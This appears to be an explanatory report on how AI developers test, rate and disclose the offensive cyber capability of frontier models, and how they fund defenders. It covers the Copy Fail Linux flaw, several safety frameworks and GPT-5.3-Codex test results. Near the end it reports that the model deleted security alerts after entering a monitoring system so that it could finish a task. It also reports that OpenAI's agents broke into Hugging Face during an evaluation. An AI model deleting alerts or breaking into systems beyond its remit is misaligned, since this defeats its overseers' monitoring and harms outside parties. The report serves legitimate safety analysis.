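# How AI developers rate and disclose the offensive cyber capability of frontier models, and how they fund defenders

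## Terms, tests and the reasoning behind funding defenders

Frontier AI models, the most capable at a given time, can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. This skill helps both the people who repair software and the people who break into it, so the companies that build the models test for it. Each company rates the result under its own safety framework, a published set of rules on which capabilities it tests for and what protection each level requires. It reports the rating in a system card, the document released with the model. Some companies now also help defenders pay for the models. In an early example, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) that it would require identity checks for its strongest security features and commit $10 million in usage credits, a prepaid allowance for its own models.

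Whether credits of this kind prevent any attacks depends on what happens to a flaw after someone finds it. Copy Fail, a Linux flaw from the spring of 2026, went through every stage in about five weeks.

### One flaw from discovery to installation

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Copy Fail was a vulnerability in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, that let anyone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. In *Copy Fail*, Im (2026) traces it to three changes kernel developers made in 2011, 2015 and 2017. Each change was reasonable alone, and for nearly a decade nobody noticed that together they created a vulnerability.

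Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, suspected that there might be flaws where two parts of the kernel meet. He described this suspicion in a short prompt for Xint Code, Theori's AI-assisted scanner. The scan took about an hour, and Copy Fail was at the top of its list.

At that moment the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. Anyone else who had found it could have exploited it before a fix existed. Much exploitation happens at this stage. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at an estimated minus 7 days, meaning that exploitation starts on average a week before the patch is released. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus 1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The average includes only exploited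 flaws, and a few very early cases can pull it down, so it does not show that attackers exploit a typical flaw before its patch is released.

Theori reported Copy Fail privately to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, in which the finder withholds the details so that a fix can come first. Maintainers are the people who review and accept changes to software, and in open-source projects they are often volunteers. The kernel's maintainers acknowledged the report on 24 March and merged a patch on 1 April. Secrecy protects users during this period only as long as nobody leaks the report or independently finds the same flaw.

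In an open-source project, though, the patch is public from the day maintainers merge it. The Copy Fail fix was public for four weeks before Theori explained what it was for. An outsider used such a gap to write an exploit for a related kernel flaw, Dirty Frag, which its finder had planned to disclose on 12 May. The outsider, who goes by SiCk, read the public fix after another researcher remarked on its similarity to Copy Fail, worked out what it repaired and published the exploit on 7 May. SiCk had no access to the private discussion. Sam James (2026), of the Gentoo Linux project, thanked SiCk on a public mailing list for making that clear and remarked on how quickly people now get from fixes to exploits. SiCk called the work N-day, a term for a vulnerability that is publicly known and often already patched.

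Theori published its account of Copy Fail on 29 April, along with a working exploit. The official notice listed fixes only for the newest kernel versions, and James pointed out the same day that older lines were still vulnerable. Most people get their kernel from a distribution such as Ubuntu or Debian, which has to prepare its own update. According to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026), on 30 April one of six major distributions had released a patch, three were still working on theirs and two were simply vulnerable. On 1 May, two days after disclosure, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) records. Attackers can act sooner. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* (2025) describes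 attempts to exploit a web software flaw within hours of its disclosure in December 2025.

Installation is the last and slowest stage. For Copy Fail, the Canadian agency told administrators to install the update and then reboot, which on a busy server means scheduling an interruption. The telecoms company Verizon studied some 13,000 organisations for its yearly report on breaches. Those organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix had risen from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). These data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, so AI did not cause the delay. Verizon's analysts, quoted by CyberScoop, blame the number of flaws and the shortage of time.

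CISA has since tried to make federal agencies respond faster. *Only 72 Hours to Act* reports that a June 2026 directive gives civilian agencies three calendar days to deal with critical flaws in internet-facing systems. They have until 7 December to adopt the new timetable. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) points out that the directive does not address flaws for which no patch exists.

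### One request, two possible senders

Lee asked the scanner to examine every part of the kernel's cryptographic code that an ordinary program can reach, and gave it one hint about where to look. An attacker could have written the same prompt. OpenAI gives a shorter example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from an owner who plans to fix them or an intruder who wants a way in. With open-source software, the word "my" doesn't help tell the two apart, since anyone can get the code. Allowing the search but forbidding the exploit doesn't help much either, because a defender often needs a working exploit to convince a sceptical maintainer that the flaw is real.

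To prevent harmful use, developers train models to refuse some requests, run classifiers (separate automatic checks that flag or block suspicious requests and outputs), monitor accounts and limit who gets access. Refusals work best where the purpose is plain, as when someone asks for help stealing passwords. When the purpose is ambiguous, a filter strict enough to stop attackers also blocks defenders, and OpenAI concedes that its restrictions have got in the way of good-faith work. Its remedy is trusted access, which applies fewer restrictions to users whose identity or organisation it has verified. This shifts the judgement from the request to the user, and it can still be wrong because verified users can lie and thieves can take over verified accounts.

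### Four kinds of test

The easiest way to measure offensive cyber capability is the capture-the-flag puzzle, a format borrowed from competitions between human hackers. The tester hides a short string of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a small program or website, and the model passes if it returns the string. A script can grade thousands of attempts. The score shows whether a model has particular skills, such as breaking a weak cipher. It is a poor guide to performance in a real intrusion, where nobody has planted a flag and much of the work is finding out what is there. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces a more realistic test environment, makes this criticism of flag-based goals, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) adds that even contests in which teams attack and defend at once run on rather simple infrastructure. Question-and-answer sets on security knowledge are even further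 from practice. According to *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), they measure foundational knowledge but little of how an agent behaves in an actual attack or defence.

Benchmarks of known vulnerabilities give the model a version of a real program with a published flaw, and the model has to trigger the flaw or build an exploit for it. Grading is still automatic, but the tester has already done part of the attacker's job by choosing a program that is certain to be vulnerable. *AgentCyberRange* argues that such tests mainly measure whether a model can reproduce a flaw, and that they leave out lateral movement, the step from the first compromised machine to others on the same network.

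Contamination is also a concern, because a model's training data may include the flaw being tested or its fix. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, after a perfect score on the ExploitBench benchmark, the company built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws to reduce this risk. New sets also become outdated, so *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) calls for regular updates. It also warns that many of the labels marking code as vulnerable or safe are unreliable, often because the surrounding context is missing. The same paper finds gaps in the defensive benchmarks, which do not test the detection of flaws across a whole project and cover only a limited range of flaw types for patching. These gaps make it harder to justify funding defenders, because testing how well a model attacks does not measure how well it repairs code.

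A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, with accounts, passwords and internal barriers. The model starts at the edge and must reach a goal inside, so the range tests whether it can string many steps together and recover from mistakes. Most ranges have no opponent. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* notes that earlier projects concentrated on building the networks and did not populate them with persistent agents. Some researchers have trained attacking and defending programs against each other, but only in abstract simulations with a few dozen machines at most. When nobody is watching the network, a model that sets off every alarm can score as well as a quiet one, though a competent security team at a real company might stop it within hours.

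Ranges are also laborious to run. *AgentCyberRange* finds that existing test software gives limited support for running many targets in parallel, and *CAIBench* reports a similar problem with benchmarks that are slow, sequential and complicated to set up. Testers will therefore tend to make fewer attempts, and one success in a handful of attempts leaves the true success rate very uncertain. A success rate alone also doesn't show how much computing an attempt used, which matters a great deal to a criminal choosing between methods.

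In expert-led work, specialists have the model search current software for unknown flaws. They usually choose a hardened target, which is a system with modern defences, such as an up-to-date browser or operating system. OpenAI did this with its model Astra, which found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. This kind of test comes closest to the harm that developers worry about, but nobody can easily repeat it or compare it across companies. The details have to stay secret until the maintainers have fixed the flaws, so outsiders must take the result on trust until then. It can also be hard to tell how much the experts contributed. With Copy Fail, for example, the scan took an hour, but it started from an insight that Lee gained from earlier work on the same part of the kernel.

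Testers often switch the safeguards off for these tests, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. The ability matters because safeguards can fail. A user may find a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help it was trained to refuse, or a thief may copy the model and remove the protections. Developers also deliberately give trusted users a version with fewer restrictions. So the developer compares the model's ability without safeguards to the framework's threshold, the written description of the level at which stronger safeguards become necessary, and tests the safeguards separately. OpenAI notes that Astra's exploit scores come from the access it plans for vetted defenders, not from the default product. The scores also may not show the most the model can do, since better tools or more attempts might raise them.

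### The case for earlier and cheaper access

Even if a model is useful to both attackers and defenders, its developer can try to give defenders access first. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (April 2025) raised part of this idea, noting that attackers can be denied access to the best systems if that access can be controlled. A full proposal, called "differential access", followed a month later in a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. Ee and Kraprayoon, who wrote the report, say in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that they coined the term there. They define it as a strategy of shaping access to AI to tilt the cybersecurity balance towards defence.

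The 2025 report proposed that developers promote access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones through vetting and tiers, and deny access to the most dangerous by default, except to a few chosen defenders. One of its schemes, a small coalition of companies whose software others depend on, closely resembles Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic launched in April 2026.

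Funding follows from the same reasoning, because a defender who may use a model but cannot afford it is no better off. The argument for it runs through a chain:

money or credits → use by defenders → confirmed findings → accepted patches → installed patches → attacks prevented

For illustration, if half of the effort were lost at each of the five arrows in the chain, about 3% would reach the end. This calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because a single patch to the Linux kernel can protect every machine that installs it. But it shows why a large figure at the start of the chain is weak evidence of what reaches the end.

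Credits can go unused because they pay for a model but not for the staff to run it. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that hospitals, utilities and ports often lack the people to supervise a new tool or fit it into systems that must keep running. When defenders do use the model, someone has to weed out the false alarms among the flaws it reports. Maintainers must then write a fix for each confirmed flaw and check that it breaks nothing. This check matters because a faulty update can cause serious disruption, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did at airports in 2024. Ee and Kraprayoon think that AI has so far sped up discovery much more than repair, and they fear that human developers will get more reports than they can handle.

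Verizon's 26% concerns the next step, installing patches, where funding discovery can do harm. A patch reveals the flaw to anyone who can read it, as Dirty Frag showed. A funded discovery therefore leaves everybody who is slow to install the fix worse off if attackers would never have found the flaw themselves, but the early fix is a gain if they would have found it anyway. Much depends on how soon attackers will have comparable tools. OpenAI expects many capable models to be widely available soon, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer being able to monitor their use or withdraw them. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate from past trends that open-weight models lag the frontier by about eight months. If that is roughly right, attackers will probably find many of these flaws before long whatever defenders do, and funding discovery looks sensible, provided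 that the patches get installed in the meantime.

Not everyone accepts that restricting access is the way to use those months. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues that the old strategy of finding and patching flaws is more effective than tiered access. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Ee and Kraprayoon also say that a head start is wasted unless someone decides which defenders need help first, turns models into tools they can use and gets those tools to them. They also acknowledge that restriction delays benefits and prevents outsiders from checking a developer's claims about a model they cannot try. They want governments to pay for much of the remaining work, and cite a US health research programme that is spending over $40 million on automated patching for hospitals. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy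 with Differential Access*, likewise call the companies' own programmes important but limited in scope, and ask the federal government to lead.

The last step, from installed patches to attacks prevented, is the hardest to check. A funder can count credits, findings and patches, but not the break-ins that were prevented, because those leave no record. An attacker who loses one way in may find another, and some of the flaws that defenders fix would never have been used in an attack.

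## How developers' safety frameworks classify cyber risk

A developer that rates a model's cyber risk has to judge attacks that nobody has carried out yet. Its safety framework makes this difficult task manageable by describing the dangerous levels of capability in advance.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels for cyber, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one, cyber uplift level 1.

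Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is harder to compare with the others. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.1, from April, as a minor update that includes a clearer threshold for AI research and development. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists two thresholds that had changed since the previous report, neither of them for cyber. One covers automating AI research and the other covers novel biological and chemical weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the policy relies on regular risk reports, a published plan for safety work and vetoes over big advances in capability.

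| Level | What triggers it | Who decides | What follows | Safeguards before internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, including by running whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets automatically, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real operations | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal group; the board can reverse the decision | Stronger security for the model; safeguards against misuse before release | Yes, for large-scale internal use, in case the model itself misbehaves |
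| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, the model develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, or it plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | As for High | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Yes, already during development |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Stronger security for the model; a written safety argument before release | Not against misuse; a separate level covers misbehaviour by the model |
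| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Cyber is not among the thresholds changed in the August 2026 report | Chief executive, board and a company trust hold vetoes, according to thezvi | Regular risk reports; delays at the company's discretion | A review before internal deployment, as part of its work on misalignment |

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a capability High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. In cyber terms, a High model lets attackers run familiar attacks in much greater volume, while a Critical model produces attacks that defenders have never seen.

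OpenAI doesn't define some of the words that decide a rating. It doesn't explain how a "reasonably hardened" target differs from a "hardened" one, or how many systems count as "many". A commentary on the 2025 text, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. OpenAI nevertheless concluded in September 2026 that its model Astra had reached Critical.

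Google DeepMind's wording is even looser. The company doesn't give a number for "severe scale", and "sufficient uplift" is nearly circular, because uplift counts as sufficient when it leads to the harm. Two careful people could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model has reached the level.

### Help for attackers and work done alone

Google DeepMind's level turns on uplift, which is the difference a model makes to human attackers:

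uplift = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

Suppose, for illustration, that criminal groups attempt 10,000 intrusions a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The yearly harm is $100 million. The groups then get a model that writes and debugs their code but doesn't complete any intrusions by itself. With its help, they attempt 40,000 intrusions a year and 3% succeed. The yearly harm rises to $600 million, so the uplift is $500 million.

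OpenAI's Critical level depends on what a model can do alone. Testers can observe this fairly directly by putting the model in a cyber range, or by giving it a current browser and seeing whether it produces a working attack. Uplift is harder to measure because testers would need to compare people with and without the model, then guess how many attackers will use it and how skilled they are. In the example above, most of the increase comes from the number of attempts, which can't be measured in a laboratory test.

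Developers partly work around this by studying what holds attackers back. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write detailed scenarios that name the attacker, the flaws, the techniques and the likely damage, and then to look for the bottlenecks where AI would help most. If the main bottleneck is a shortage of people who can write exploits, a test of exploit writing is a rough substitute for a trial with real attackers. Its value depends on how accurate the scenario is, and attackers may use the model in ways the scenario doesn't cover.

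Google DeepMind measures additional harm against a baseline world without generative AI. When OpenAI decides which risks to track, it asks whether someone could have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021. Because both baselines lie in the past, a model doesn't drop below a threshold just because attackers already have an equally capable one. Both companies consider other models only later, when they decide what safeguards to apply.

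A hypothetical model shows how far the two approaches can diverge. It adapts published exploits to new versions of a program, writes convincing phishing messages and repairs broken attack tools. A criminal group that uses it works five times faster, but a person still has to choose the targets and help the model when it gets stuck. It breaks into two machines when working alone in a cyber range, then gets no further.

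Under OpenAI's framework, this model probably falls short of High because it cannot automate an operation from end to end and doesn't discover vulnerabilities. The word "including" in OpenAI's definition leaves room to argue that the model still qualifies because it removes the bottleneck of skilled labour, but both of the definition's examples involve automation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects to this focus on automation, arguing that AI may give human attackers a massive boost well before it automates their work.

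The model's failure in the cyber range matters much less under Google DeepMind's framework. The model reaches cyber uplift level 1 if thousands of groups could use it and the extra damage they would do in total is severe. The company must then argue in writing that release is safe.

If the model improved until it could find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems from a one-sentence goal, without an operator, OpenAI would rate it Critical and would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind would still place it at cyber uplift level 1, because it has no second cyber level, and would apply the same cyber rules as for the weaker model.

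OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with new laws, brings the two ideas closer together. The middle of its three cyber tiers covers models that provide "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks, and the same sentence includes the examples of automation from the High definition. The made-up model fits this tier better than High, although OpenAI's other document would still govern its strictest safeguards.

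### Google's early warning

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model against its critical levels before the model's first external release. It can skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It reassesses later versions only if they are materially more capable and the improvement could undermine its earlier case that the risk was acceptable. To decide whether to reassess, it checks how further-trained versions perform on general benchmarks and sometimes runs lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests.

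A model could still pass the critical level between two full assessments. Google DeepMind therefore sets an alert threshold slightly below it. The gap has to be large enough to cover the progress that models make before the next assessment. In a simplified form:

alert threshold ≤ critical level − (rate of progress × time between assessments)

If the critical level were a score of 80 on some test, models gained 5 points a month and the company tested them every three months, the alert threshold would have to be 65 or lower. If models improved twice as fast, the threshold would have to drop to 50, or the company would have to test more often. Google DeepMind allows for both lowering the threshold and testing more often when its safety buffer looks too small. Its actual thresholds are less simple, because they may combine test results with expert assessments and other information.

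The company bases the tests behind the alert, which it calls early warning evaluations, on scenarios of how an attack might unfold. Testers try to give the model the tools and computing power that a product developer or attacker would probably supply, since the model may score lower without them.

When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google DeepMind must work out how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. Most plans will involve stronger safeguards. If the company finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold. That is reasonable when the original threshold was too low, but it also lets the company change a threshold that its own model has crossed. The framework does not commit the company to publishing where the threshold is or when it moves.

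In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower set of official levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but less than severe. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions, but not cyber risk. If a model's hacking ability falls between the alert threshold and the critical level, the response therefore depends on the plan that the company draws up. Google DeepMind (2025) states that it applies some safeguards before models reach critical levels, as part of normal development.

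OpenAI handles uncertainty differently. It runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached a level. The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the results and can ask for a deeper investigation, such as attacks by human experts or tests by an outside organisation. The automated tests measure only stand-ins for the capability itself, so a low score can help to rule a level out but, as OpenAI points out, a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it.

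OpenAI has sometimes applied the higher rating when the evidence was unclear, because it could not rule that level out. It first treated a model as High in February 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical for Astra, more than three weeks before it settled on that rating.

The companies' public ratings are hard to compare because they handle uncertainty differently. When a model might be near the critical level, Google DeepMind triggers an alert and prepares a response plan. OpenAI can respond to similar doubts by putting the model in the higher category. A "High" rating for one model and "critical level not reached" for another therefore don't show that the first is more capable of cyberattacks.

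### What a rating obliges the developer to do

Both companies start by protecting the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without safeguards. For a High model, OpenAI requires encryption, strict limits on employee access, constant monitoring and outside audits, among other measures. Google DeepMind recommends security level 2+, which builds on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The extra measures are meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, and may include background checks and a team that looks for intruders around the clock.

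Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model with strong cyber skills, but thinks higher security would harm innovation too much to be justified for this risk. It recommends security level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of its own AI research teams. If a model with strong cyber skills were stolen, it expects automated defence and "social adaptation" to limit the damage. This reasoning depends on defenders adapting quickly, but in Verizon's data, organisations took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Someone with stolen weights could do a lot of damage in that time.

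Before releasing a model rated High, OpenAI must write a report on how its safeguards deal with each plausible route to severe harm. It can argue that users won't be able to get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much damage, or that the people with access are trustworthy, so trusted access can be part of the case for release. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and allows a small private release to count as less risky than a public one.

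OpenAI's guidelines for a model rated High also include contributing to better policies and tools for cyber defence, although the framework sets no amount for this help and no test of whether it works. The cyber section of Google DeepMind's framework does not list helping defenders.

The companies differ most over the development and use of models internally. For a model rated High for cyber capability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself before employees use it on a large scale. The company reasons that a model able to break out of its restrictions could disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to track every other risk. For a model rated Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

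Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. It considers background checks and access limits sufficient against misuse by employees. A separate level, for stealth and situational awareness, covers the danger that a model acts on its own. A model reaches this level when the company cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google DeepMind then assesses the risk periodically, including the risk from sensitive internal work such as building security systems. A model that was excellent at hacking but poor at hiding its actions could therefore reach the cyber level and face no extra restrictions on internal use, apart from the protection of its weights.

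In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use in which models had tools. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review at each step from research to employee use to public release. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

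At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This looks like the strictest rule in any of these documents, but OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard itself, since the 2025 text describes such safeguards only for High. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document when Astra approached the threshold in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

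A Critical rating does not bar OpenAI from releasing a model. GPT-6 Astra, which has that rating, went on sale in September. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which has the same rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the protections that the company added for its own staff and for customers.

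### Who can say no

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership picks the group's members, who serve for a year at a time. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision. Leadership may decide without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying it. The strongest check is the board of directors, which can reverse decisions and whose Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports.

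Google DeepMind assigns the same task to an "appropriate governance function" without naming its members. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new security standard and the lower capability levels, but calls the governance section thin and criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. OpenAI's written arrangement is clearer, but at both companies the people who approve a release work for the business that profits from it.

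Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed rules. Version 3 of its policy dropped an earlier commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's reason is that blindly following such a rule while competitors press on would not make the world safer. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers aspirational goals. thezvi credits Anthropic with openly admitting that it would not keep the promise, but holds that it broke its word to people who had relied on it and made future agreements between companies harder. On this reading, outsiders now have to trust Anthropic's judgement because little in the policy binds the company.

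Discretion can also lead to caution. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic postponed its newest model in November to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, which left him to decide what would count as satisfactory. Outsiders can't check such a decision against a published threshold, whether it favours release or delay.

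Competitors' releases also matter in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind counts similar models with weak safeguards as one reason to consider its own release less risky, and sets none of those conditions.

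The argument has some force, since a safeguard does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by perhaps eight months. Under rules like these, a safeguard could become optional soon after a developer introduces it, even though the harm it was meant to prevent would be no smaller.

### Legal duties

The frameworks began as voluntary promises. According to thezvi, Anthropic counts it as a success of its early policy that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also wrote frameworks, and that two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, later adopted the idea. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires developers to publish their frameworks and follow them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models lists cyber offence as a systemic risk, its term for a large-scale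 danger that developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce.

OpenAI addresses both with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, which includes practices that go further than the law requires. The Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower threshold for harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

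OpenAI's top cyber tier repeats the Critical definition almost word for word, and its middle tier takes over most of High, even though a lower threshold for harm might be expected to bring in weaker models. The only addition is a lower tier for models that offer no more than public resources do, or that give material technical help to attackers who use known methods. It is hard to see why causing a billion dollars of damage should require roughly the same capabilities as causing hundreds of times as much. A gang with modest tools might do the smaller amount by attacking one badly protected target.

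The clearest additions concern disclosure. OpenAI writes a report on each covered model that gives its assessment, its reasons for accepting the remaining risk, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. Every six months it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can leave a report unchanged if, for instance, the model's capabilities have not materially changed or a more capable model is due within a month. It also has procedures for reporting serious safety incidents to the authorities by the legal deadlines.

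These duties cover less of OpenAI's internal work than the Preparedness Framework does. The legal document applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might evade oversight. An attack during testing, like the one on Hugging Face, can start well before a model is released.

A company required to follow its published framework is also bound only by the current version. OpenAI commits to publishing material changes to its legal framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. A developer could therefore probably rewrite an inconvenient cyber threshold without breaking the rule, as long as it did so publicly.

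## GPT-5.3-Codex and the first High rating, February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks, on 5 February 2026 and applied its High cybersecurity level, which is for models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, describes that earlier model as very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* says the same of the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the new model reaches High but applied the level because it could not rule it out.

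### The tests

OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It matched each skill with a test and set a minimum score, which it calls a canary threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three thresholds, which no earlier model had done.

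The security company Irregular tested the model separately and published its results in Irregular's *Model Evaluation*.

| Test | What counts as success | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, professional capture-the-flag puzzles | At least one success in 12 attempts | No material change | – |
| OpenAI, CVE-Bench (flaws in web applications) | Average success of single attempts | 90% | 87% |
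| OpenAI, Cyber Range (15 simulated networks) | At least one success in 16 attempts | 80% | 53% |
| Irregular, network attacks | Average success over several runs | 86% | 68% |
| Irregular, finding and exploiting flaws | Average success over several runs | 72% | 75% |
| Irregular, evading detection | Average success over several runs | 53% | 52% |
| Irregular, CyScenarioBench (multi-stage attacks) | Completing a scenario | None completed | – |

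For the puzzles, OpenAI gave the model a Linux machine with common attack tools. Each puzzle required at least two linked exploitation steps, and no textbook example would solve it. The scoring was generous. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a puzzle 5% of the time would therefore get credit for it 46% of the time if given 12 attempts. This is a sensible way to look for the most a model can do, but it shows little about how often the model fails. OpenAI also says that the puzzles leave out phishing and other parts of a real campaign.

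CVE-Bench comes closer to measuring reliability. The model has to probe a web application from outside, with only a general description of its goal and no source code or hints about the flaw. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges because it had trouble adapting the rest to its systems, and it gave the model three attempts at each. It measured average success because frequent failures raise an attacker's costs and make the attacker easier to notice.

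OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, yet GPT-5.3-Codex scores only three percentage points away from it on this test of consistency. With 102 attempts per model, the gap is about three successes, which could easily be chance. OpenAI calls the two models' performance comparable. It also cautions that the benchmark covers only web applications, where flaws have less widespread effects than flaws in operating systems.

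GPT-5.3-Codex improved more in the cyber range, where it solved 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program elsewhere on the network, figure out how it worked and then break into the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI told them the memory addresses they needed. In another, it maintained control of a remote machine over connections that kept failing.

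GPT-5.3-Codex failed one scenario about forging certificates and redirecting network traffic, another about stolen credentials, and a third that required it to evade security software. In the third, its first attempts set off so many alarms that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used it to enter the security monitoring system, deleted the alerts and retrieved the flag. OpenAI closed this unintended route, and the model kept trying similar tricks without success.

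Even so, one success in 16 attempts was enough to pass a scenario, so a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would pass more than half the time. Like most ranges, this one had no active defenders, and its networks held fewer distractions than a network in everyday use. An 80% pass rate therefore doesn't mean the model would succeed in 80% of real intrusions, or even in 80% of its attempts in the range.

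Irregular found less improvement. Its testers allowed up to 1,000 tool calls per run and restarted the model when it gave up or asked for hints. GPT-5.3-Codex often found a plausible way in, but it lost track of what it was doing over several stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption was wrong. Irregular judged it materially similar to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. The comparison is imperfect because Irregular ran the older models with its own agent software and the new one with OpenAI's. Still, OpenAI's evidence of a clear improvement comes mainly from scenarios OpenAI designed and graded itself.

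The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also had early access. Its experts used the model to find new bugs in open and closed software, and reported that it was still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. This is evidence that the model can help experts find flaws, but OpenAI doesn't say how many bugs they found or how serious they were.

### When a level cannot be ruled out

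OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High, yet it applies the High safeguards to a model that passes them.

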